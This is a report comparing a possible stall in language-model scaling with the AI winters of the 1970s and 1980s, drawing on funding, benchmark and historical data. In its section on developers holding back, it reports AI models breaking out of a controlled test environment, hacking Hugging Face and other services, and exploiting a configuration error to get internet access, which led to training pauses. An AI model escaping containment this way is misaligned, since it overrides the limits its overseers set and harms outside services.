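# How a stall in language-model scaling would differ from the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s

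## What an AI winter is, and what a stall in scaling would be

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fall well below an earlier peak. People usually count two, one in the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s. Much of the money in the field now goes into large language models, programs that learn to predict text and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power and data to train a model, or more computing power to run it. People who predict a third winter usually have a failure of scaling in mind.

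That prediction joins two events. A stall is a lasting slowdown in the growth of capability at the frontier (the most capable models of the day), whatever its cause. A bust is a sharp fall in investment and company valuations. Either can happen alone. Jet airliners cruise hardly faster today than they did in the 1960s, yet air travel kept growing for decades. In the dot-com bust, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while the number of people online kept rising. On a far smaller scale, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196* that share prices fell in November 2026 in the same weeks that AI systems were producing new mathematical proofs.

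### Four measures

Four things can fall, though not necessarily together. Capability growth is how fast the best models improve. Investment is the money companies, funds and governments put into AI. Research activity is how many people work on AI and how much they publish and build. Use is how much people and firms run the systems.

For any of these, depth is how far the measure falls from its peak, as a share of that peak, and length is how many years it takes to return there. The same downturn could be 60 per cent deep and nine years long measured by investment, but 5 per cent deep and one year long measured by use. "Shallower and shorter than the 1980s" therefore has no meaning unless the writer names the measure. Capability growth is a rate, so a stall means a drop in the yearly gain. Capability itself seldom drops, because developers can keep running a trained model.

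### How scaling works

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The usual score is the loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

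The computing power that training takes, or training compute, is roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a larger budget buys a larger model, more text, or both. Over many orders of magnitude researchers have found that loss falls along a power law:

L = E + a / C^b

Here C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. If b = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 per cent, and halving that part takes about a million times the compute. Returns have diminished from the beginning, so steady progress has depended on repeatedly multiplying the inputs. Pretraining can stall because the loss falls more slowly than the formula predicts, or because developers stop multiplying the inputs.

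Scaling can stall for lack of data, because good text is finite and a model learns less each time it repeats the same text. Developers can have models write new training text, but the prospects for this are mixed. The sign of a stall would be a much larger training run that improves the loss by less than its developers had predicted from smaller runs. Outsiders rarely see such numbers, though OpenAI did publish how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved, according to Mowshowitz. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use perplexity to coordinate a slowdown.

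Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. The method therefore depends on the checker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, credits the method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction. Diminishing returns from reinforcement learning could therefore be uneven, with scores still rising on tasks a program can grade and hardly improving on others.

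Developers can also use more computing power at inference, when the trained model runs, by letting it reason for longer before it answers or by running many copies. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, then k independent attempts solve it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent with ten attempts, 88 with twenty and 98.5 with forty. If p = 0, more attempts don't help, and even when an attempt succeeds, somebody still has to recognise the right answer. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments that extra agents mainly bring speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very fast and may stop. He concedes that the data are thin. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the point matters while the underlying models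 keep improving.

### Three causes of a stall

**Returns to scale fall.** Developers would keep multiplying their inputs but gain less than before. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of artificial intelligence, found in November 2026 that scaling is hitting limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached nearly the opposite view that month. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October and saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Neither finding settles much. METR's understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the work, and it has no confidence in this particular conclusion. Anthropic also removed from the public version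 most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

**Growth in computing power ends for lack of money, electricity or chips.** In this case scaling would still work, but nobody could afford or build the next step. There is no sign yet of such an end in chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch also estimates that all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 could serve 4.6 times as much agent work as the stock of a year earlier, according to the Russian site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Much of that increase came from one change of chip generation, which in Epoch's model multiplied inference capacity per chip by eight. Epoch expects some slowing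 here, because the next change should multiply it by only about 2.2.

Funding looks tighter. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. The largest cloud and data-centre companies issued $279 billion of that, over two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025. Lenders have begun to distinguish between borrowers. In three months, the extra interest they demand for credit risk rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. Electricity is a separate limit, since a company can own the chips and still be waiting for a grid connection.

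**Developers or governments could hold development back** even if the money and the returns were both there. Developers briefly did so several times in 2026.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. The company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited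 internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. By OpenAI's count, that pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

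Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had chosen to move the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had already called for developers to improve their models more slowly. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the delay was meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment with human values, and that no incident prompted it. *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* (Sambad English) adds that smaller research projects continue and that Amodei will extend the delay if the safety work has not satisfied him by January. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. But it grants that the company's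 share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk, so some delay probably did take place.

A pause of eleven days or six weeks at one company is not a stall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does want a law that would let regulators block training runs, and he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. If rules like these bound every developer for years, they could cause a stall even though the technology still worked.

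### Whether there is a stall now

The figures published between October and early December 2026 show no stall. Whether they show an acceleration is harder to say.

The broadest of them is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into a single scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Frontier scores had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch data insight of September 2026. Epoch has moved the index to a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology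 to use a Bayesian model*, so comparisons with old scores need some caution.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In May METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that long. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that the best models now finish tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, the length will increase tenfold in a year, slightly faster than the four-month doubling in the earlier chart.

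The case for an acceleration comes mainly from METR's work inside Anthropic. METR estimates that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and is sure that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimate relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

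All of these measures favour work that a program can score. Models do worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful; the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work.

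The dissenters build on gaps like these. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of reliance on scaling, disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, as the newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. His objection is to what the models are, and would stand whether or not they were still improving. Naam questions how fast they are improving. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argued that AI systems that help build their successors meet diminishing returns at every step. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November, uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. In it, he finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening.

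OpenAI's figures support Naam's claim that the famous charts overstate what the models can do at work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the task length at which they succeed half the time at a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's suite, although the two sets of tasks differ. Naam's evidence shows slower growth than forecast, but the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

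## How far AI fell in the 1970s and after 1987, and for how long

Popular histories date the two AI winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The first dates match funding cuts at a few laboratories and in one country, but AI research as a whole kept growing. The second dates match the closure of the big programmes and companies of the 1980s, but by several measures the field did not regain its earlier level until the early 2010s or later.

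### Machine translation loses its money

The first big cut in AI funding came before either winter. From the mid-1950s the US military and the CIA paid researchers to build programs that would translate Russian. A demonstration in 1954 handled 49 carefully chosen sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and researchers expected to move on to ordinary text. They got stuck, largely because many words have several meanings, and a program can't choose the right meaning without some information about the subject of the text.

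The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA set up a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to investigate the lack of progress in machine translation. In 1966 the panel concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for the work then dried up, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in the Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023).

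Machine translation lost nearly all its American funding after the ALPAC report, but the rest of AI was hardly affected. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had raised Stanford's allocation the year before the report, and a new AI centre opened at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) the year it came out, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one ARPA project with a budget of $2.3 million a year spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

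### Why Britain commissioned the Lighthill report

Seven years later a report by the mathematician James Lighthill did similar damage to British AI. He wrote it in 1972 for the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, and the council published it in 1973.

The council helped set up a large AI department at the University of Edinburgh in the 1960s. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, describes how the council had come to doubt the results by the early 1970s, just as Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, were asking for more money for expensive American computers. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had done much of the Edinburgh department's administration, left in 1970, and his colleagues quarrelled over who should take that work over and who could use the computers. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and debated Lighthill in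 public, explains in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the head of the council, Brian Flowers, wanted help deciding which AI projects to support.

Flowers chose an outsider. Lighthill, in *Artificial Intelligence*, presented his survey as a lay person's view of the subject after two months of reading and of talking to researchers. He charged for 39 days' work, according to papers that the historian Jon Agar (2020) cites in *What is science for?*

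Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for factories. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and mind. Category B was the bridge between the two, mainly the attempt to build intelligent robots. He approved of A and C, though he found disappointments in both, and thought B had achieved very little.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that looks for a proof or plans a robot's movements tries sequences of steps. If there are ten options at each step, there are 10^n sequences of n steps, so a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The power law for language models implies similar diminishing returns from computing power,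 but Edinburgh's researchers were struggling to get money for one good machine.

Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, but also traces his criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh laboratory. On either account, the council had doubts before Lighthill wrote the report, so it is weaker evidence that AI had failed than its reputation suggests.

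Still, Lighthill had support among people who knew the work. The council printed four replies beside his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Michie defended AI and asked for better computers. But Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions. So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the Edinburgh department and valued AI mainly as a way to understand the brain.

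Public money for basic AI research in Britain then dried up quickly, according to Bushell. It returned on a large scale only about ten years later, in 1983, with the government's Alvey programme.

Lighthill denied that he had done any harm. In a letter of November 1982 that Agar quotes, he claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". But he was defending his own record, and a month earlier Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Some AI research certainly survived there, but their recommendation suggests that the centre lacked some of what it needed.

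### What American laboratories lost

AI researchers in the United States depended on one funder, ARPA. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA chose groups it already knew, without formal competition, and did not ask them to promise particular results.

Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, then barred the agency from funding work with no direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* cites section 203 of Public Law 91-121, which Senator Mike Mansfield sponsored and Congress passed in 1969. If both accounts describe the same restriction, it became law about four years before the cuts of 1973 and 1974, so the law alone would not explain their timing well. The agency, which had become DARPA in 1972, must have had some choice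 about how strictly to apply it.

Some projects lost their funding, including SRI's robot project. Peter Hart, one of its researchers, moved into expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Hans Moravec, who was working on robots at Stanford, later recalled talk at DARPA of cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. Nils Nilsson, who was at SRI, remembered a much milder decline, writing in *Conferences, Books, and Funding* (Nilsson, 2013) that support for basic research "grew and then waned a bit".

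The National Research Council found that DARPA provided most US support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, but moved from open-ended research at a few centres towards applied work at more places. DARPA also kept funding a large speech-recognition project until 1976. A laboratory that had relied on unrestricted grants could therefore lose much of its funding while total spending on AI fell by less or stayed level.

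### Was there a first winter?

Haigh thinks AI did not shrink in the 1970s. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

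He also uses Google's Ngram Viewer to see how often books in English used the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its use stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period historians usually describe as a golden age, but growth recovered by 1970 and continued steadily through the rest of the decade.

Haigh suggests that so many people remember a winter because those who lost the most also did the most to write the history. MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still supplied most of the prominent speakers at the main international AI conference in 1977, for which nearly 1,000 people registered. Their researchers and graduates also wrote the memoirs. Researchers at smaller universities who had never had a large DARPA contract had much less to lose.

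The membership figures are good evidence of interest in AI but little evidence of funding. Joining SIGART didn't require a research grant, and a programmer who wanted to read its bulletin counted the same as the head of a laboratory, so membership could triple while the budget of every large laboratory fell.

It is also unclear how much of the growth was due to AI. SIGART grew by a little over 20 per cent a year from 1973 to 1978. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science awarded in the United States grew about sixfold in ten years, from 2,388 in 1970–71 to 15,121 in 1980–81, or about 20 per cent a year. AI was therefore gaining ground relative to the ACM but only roughly keeping pace with the supply of new computer scientists, though growth at that rate is still far from a winter.

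Word counts are weaker evidence because they also rise with attention that doesn't fund research. Several books of the period attacked AI, and a critic's use of the phrase raises the count as much as a supporter's. HAL, the murderous computer in the 1968 film *2001*, also helped make AI a subject of public debate.

Agar's study helps to separate the British case from the American one. In Britain, a funder with doubts about one department and the price of its computers asked for a report and acted on it. This local funding decision did not require a loss of faith in AI elsewhere. Haigh finds it unclear how far, if at all, Lighthill's attack on one controversial laboratory led to cuts in other countries.

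This report defines an AI winter as a fall in both funding and interest. By that definition, the field as a whole had no winter in the 1970s, though basic research in Britain did, and a few American laboratories had a bad stretch. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's AI programme of the 1980s, calls the earlier period "AI Autumn", which seems about right.

### From boom to bust in the 1980s

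There's no such dispute about the next downturn, which followed a boom in expert systems. DEC's XCON, a program for configuring computer orders, had made these systems look profitable. Governments spent heavily too, as Japan's Fifth Generation project prompted the United States and Britain to start their own programmes. Hart recalled that new expert-system companies seemed to appear at a rate of one a week. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI, mostly on in-house departments.

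Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built for AI work, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with them. Jack Schwartz became director of DARPA's main computing office that November, and at the end of the year the agency gave up its flagship attempt to build a self-driving land vehicle. The technology had disappointed, but general budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

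Expert systems faded more slowly. Companies had bought them to replace scarce specialists and found they had to hire other specialists to keep the rules up to date. A shortage of AI staff had pushed up wages, so few customers could afford them. Sales slumped, and investors stopped funding new companies. By the early 1990s, most of the companies that sold Lisp machines and software had failed. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

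Universities took even longer to recover. In *Between the Booms*, another of his *Communications of the ACM* columns, Haigh reports that grants became harder to get once AI was out of fashion, so there were fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs. Conference attendance dropped sharply and reached its lowest point around 1999, twelve years after the Lisp machine market collapsed.

### The worst case that Drew McDermott imagined

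Some researchers had warned that this could happen. Technology's Stories observes that promises about AI in its first two booms were rarely kept but were essential to its funding. In 1984 the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, warned there that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He described a worst case for 1989, though he thought it unlikely. He said some people were calling it the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

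In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh says that everything in the forecast had happened by 1989, but immediately qualifies the claim. The forecast does less well when its items are checked one at a time.

McDermott's first item was that DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative "collapses miserably as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". The vehicle project did end, two years before his date. He was broadly right about the initiative as a whole, but a few years early. It disappeared after about 1990 into a programme for supercomputers and networks, according to the review *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, which calls it misleading to describe the whole effort as a failure. The initiative's speech-recognition work went well, and research it funded at Carnegie Mellon helped later self-driving vehicles.

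He next imagined that the Fifth Generation project would go nowhere and that the Japanese government would at once withdraw from computing. The project did fall short, but it was still running in 1989, and when it ended the government immediately began another ten-year computing programme.

In the scenario, every start-up failed. Most of the Lisp companies did fail, but some were still in business in 1989. IntelliCorp, one of the best-known sellers of expert-system software, survived by switching to other kinds of programming tools.

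McDermott also imagined Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies losing interest. Texas Instruments did abandon the field by the early 1990s, but DEC still had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989. In the late 1980s, IBM was extending its statistical methods from speech to translation, and Bell Labs was training programs to read handwritten digits. IBM didn't regard its speech research as AI, which may be why accounts of the AI winter leave such work out.

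The fifth item, that nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, was wrong. Grants became scarcer, but DARPA remained the main American funder of AI through the 1990s. Cyc, a huge attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could use, had the support of an industrial consortium until 1994 and then continued in a private company.

Finally, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Many did, although it took longer than five years. Vendors sold rule-based programs as "business logic" in the 1990s, and neural network researchers usually preferred "machine learning" to "AI" until recently. But not everybody dropped the name. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig called their 1995 book, the standard textbook of the period, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

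McDermott considered his scenario unlikely, but it came close to what happened. He was right about the direction of almost every change. His absolute claims, about "every" company and "any" money, were mostly wrong, and several of the events he described happened after 1989.

### Depth and length

The table sets out what each measure did. In the British row, the length runs only until large-scale funding returned.

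| Measure | How far it fell | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **1970s** | | |
| SIGART membership | No fall: 1,241 in 1973, 3,500 in mid-1978 | None |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | No fall | None |
| British money for basic AI research | Steeply; amount unknown | About 10 years, to 1983 |
| ARPA money at leading US laboratories | Sharply in some places; total unknown | Unknown |
| **After the 1980s boom** | | |
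| Conference attendance | Sharply, from 1986 to about 1999; percentage unknown | About 25 years, to the early 2010s |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | More than two-thirds by 2010, and still falling | More than 20 years |
| Research grants | Harder to get; amount unknown | Unknown |
| Money for AI start-ups | Close to nothing | About 25 years or more, to some time after 2012 |
| University teaching posts | No sign of large losses | None visible |

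The column for depth is the weakest. Haigh gives the years when attendance peaked and bottomed out but not the number of people, so we know how long the fall lasted but not how large it was. His columns don't give yearly AI budgets for DARPA or the National Science Foundation either. The only usable number is for word frequency, the measure least related to money. How far investment fell after 1987 remains largely unknown, which makes it hard to support a claim that a modern downturn would be shallower.

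How long the declines lasted is better established than how far AI fell. The usual figure of six years for the second winter runs from 1987, when the Lisp machine market collapsed and DARPA changed course, to 1993, where Roland and Shiman end their history of Strategic Computing. Japan had closed its Fifth Generation project the year before. Those six years measure how long the boom's institutions took to collapse. Recovery from the 1986 peak took until the early 2010s, about 25 years, of which roughly 13 were decline.

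The 25 years that conference attendance took to recover should be read with caution, because the people attending changed. By 1984 the AAAI meeting was beginning to feel like a trade show, so the 1986 peak probably included many salespeople and potential customers, whose departure accounted for part of the later fall. In the 1980s two general conferences dominated, but by the early 2010s the field had spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. Total attendance recovered, but the old AI community never returned to its former level.

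The frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books exaggerates the field's decline, because some researchers renamed their AI projects as machine learning and carried on with the same research. "Expert systems" was as common in books as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and its use then fell even faster, but companies kept using rules to automate work under other names.

Prizes are an even worse measure of AI's decline. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1976 and 1993, a period that includes the entire boom. The similar gap between 1995 and 2010 is therefore poor evidence of the winter's severity.

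Teaching barely suffered. Haigh has seen no evidence that courses disappeared or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other areas of computer science. In 1988 an ACM task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computer science. In 1991, when the AI industry was already shrinking, the model curriculum of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society included it among ten areas that every student should cover, though for only nine hours of lectures. Tenure protects professors from changes of fashion but new research students have no such protection, so a count of teaching posts would have missed most of the damage to research.

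AI kept improving and gaining users after investment fell. In 1984, IBM had a speech recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary that needed a mainframe running overnight to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, people could buy software that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer. In the early 2000s, millions of robot vacuum cleaners were in use, made by a company that the head of MIT's AI laboratory had founded with his students. This progress did little for AI's reputation, partly because much of it wasn't called AI.

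Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Haigh cites a study by Y. Shin showing that AI publications and funding in South Korea both rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He warns that historians writing in English have treated AI as an almost entirely British and American project. The second winter may have been less worldwide than its name suggests, although growth in one country doesn't cancel out the decline elsewhere, and South Korea had a much smaller AI field to begin with.

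## Three views of what would follow a stall

By some measures, AI took about 25 years to recover from the bust of the late 1980s. Writers on the present boom disagree about whether a stall in scaling would lead to anything similar. Some expect an "AI autumn", a mild and short decline, because they think the conditions that made the last winter so deep have gone. Others think the 1980s are still the best guide, since people in that boom also had seemingly good reasons for confidence. Some economists and historians instead compare AI with railways and telecoms, where investors lost fortunes on technologies that remained in wide use.

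All three views describe what would happen if scaling stalled, so someone can expect a severe bust after a stall and still think one unlikely.

### An AI autumn

Carlos Fenollosa (2025), in *The end of the winters*, makes the case in a short blog post. He grants at the start that there is a bubble, in the sense that AI companies' valuations are too high for their profits. He then argues roughly as follows:

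1. The past winters came when big promises failed and researchers had little but useless models to show for the money.
2. Today's models are useful now, and would stay useful for decades even if they never improved again.
3. If the companies behind them failed, the models and the hardware would still exist.
4. Researchers don't need huge sums to make progress. If capital dried up, they would work on smaller models and more efficient designs.

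He concludes that a winter like the earlier ones is more or less impossible and that the worst to expect is an autumn. (He offers "AI autumn" as a new term, though Roland and Shiman had used it in 2002 for the 1970s.)

The second premise matters most, and it would have been hard to defend in 1973. Haigh, whose history of the earlier booms appeared in the same series of columns, compares the two eras in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*. He describes twentieth-century AI as mostly academic, funded by governments and rarely applied outside the laboratory, whereas AI in this century is mostly commercial, funded by investors and widely applied by the big technology companies. Haigh wrote this in 2024 and criticizes language models as "engines of bullshit", so he had no reason to favor them in the comparison.

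However, Fenollosa's autumn would be mild only for use and research. Investment could do as badly as it did at any point in the 1980s, since his four premises don't rule out a fall of 80 per cent. He even expects some good to come of such a fall, because cheaper chips would help consumers and a shortage of money might push researchers towards better designs.

The view that investment would also fall only slightly depends on a further premise, that investors are paying for products that already make sense and so would stay when progress slowed. The technology analyst Benedict Evans comes close to saying this. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, quotes him as saying that nobody has to believe in artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across most mental work) to think generative AI is a big thing. Evans says the spending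 is mostly about changes to advertising, search, software and social networks. He also compares it with spending in the oil and gas industry, about $600 billion a year, and finds it large but not impossible.

That comparison is out of date. *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (Daily Maverick, 2026) cites Bloomberg data that put the largest data-centre companies' AI-related capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. His point about what investors are buying doesn't depend on the comparison, though.

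Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, found similar confidence among people who advise companies on technology. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester told her that corporate clients were adjusting their plans for AI rather than pulling back. Bill Briggs, the chief technology officer of Deloitte, did not expect a repeat of the dot-com bust. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG called a winter a remote possibility and said that the many pilot projects skeptics counted as failures were ordinary testing. These people talk to customers regularly, so their views carry some weight, but they work for firms that sell research and advice about AI, and they spoke a year before the share-price falls of November 2026.

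The best numbers for this view come from the Chinese research outlet Beating, which built a database of 914 AI companies and 1,742 funding and valuation events, covering fifteen waves of enthusiasm since 1956. It published its findings in *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (虎嗅网, 2026). Funding for individual waves did collapse, falling by 86 per cent in two years for office-automation companies and by 67 per cent for computer vision. But private investment in AI as a whole never stayed at half its earlier level for long, because investors moved their money from one kind of AI to the next. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the AI companies that failed over the past forty years were absorbed into other companies. On this view, if language models stalled, the money might go into robots, for example, and many of the engineers would follow it.

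I would not rely on the finding that total private investment never halved for long when discussing the 1980s. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes investors who stopped funding new expert-system companies, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. It probably describes the years since about 2012 best. Moving money within AI is also harder when one kind of AI takes so much of it. Beating's analysts rate the present wave the hottest and most concentrated of the fifteen, with AI taking 82.7 per cent of American venture capital, and they think a retreat would damage the wider economy more than the earlier ones did.

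### Another winter

The case for another winter rests on precedent. In the 1980s AI had paying customers, working products and governments racing one another, and a long winter still followed. Optimists point to the same things now, but features that both booms share can't be a reason to expect a different ending. Optimists have to show that revenue or use is so much greater this time that the outcome would change. Until somebody shows that, it is sensible to expect years of reduced money and interest after a disappointed boom. The present boom feels different to people inside it, but that is weak evidence because the last one did too.

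Ted Senator's paper for AAAI's 2026 conference, *Implications for AI Research*, supplies much of the detail for this argument. Senator sets aside whether language models can reason or will lead to AGI, and asks what happened to an earlier technique once people understood its limits.

In the 1980s, AI had serious customers such as IBM, Digital Equipment, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors, which all developed expert systems for internal use. Researchers were so much in demand that articles from 1985 and 1986 implied that qualified AI scientists could choose among sponsors. Senator suspects that this attitude drove some future sponsors away.

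Then the limits of expert systems became clear. They gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered, had no common sense and couldn't learn. They also tended to do only a small part of somebody's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnosed well saved hardly any time. Language models have some of the same problems. Senator points out that nobody has curated the knowledge they take from the internet, and that much of it may be wrong. He also cites the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NANDA project, which reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing in 2025, and a Stanford figure that 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one function. Both figures can be true, since a firm can abandon most of its pilots and keep one, but they suggest that adoption rates are a poor measure of how much value customers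 are getting.

Senator's account of the software companies is less familiar, and I think it is the most useful part of the comparison. Firms such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold "shells", which were expert systems without the rules. Customers were supposed to add their own knowledge, but that turned out to be the expensive part, and they wanted a finished system for their own line of work. All four of the leading firms he names eventually closed, sold out to larger companies or sold their assets. He doesn't extend the point to today's developers, but a pessimist easily could, because a general-purpose model resembles a shell if each customer must adapt it, check it and connect it to its own databases.

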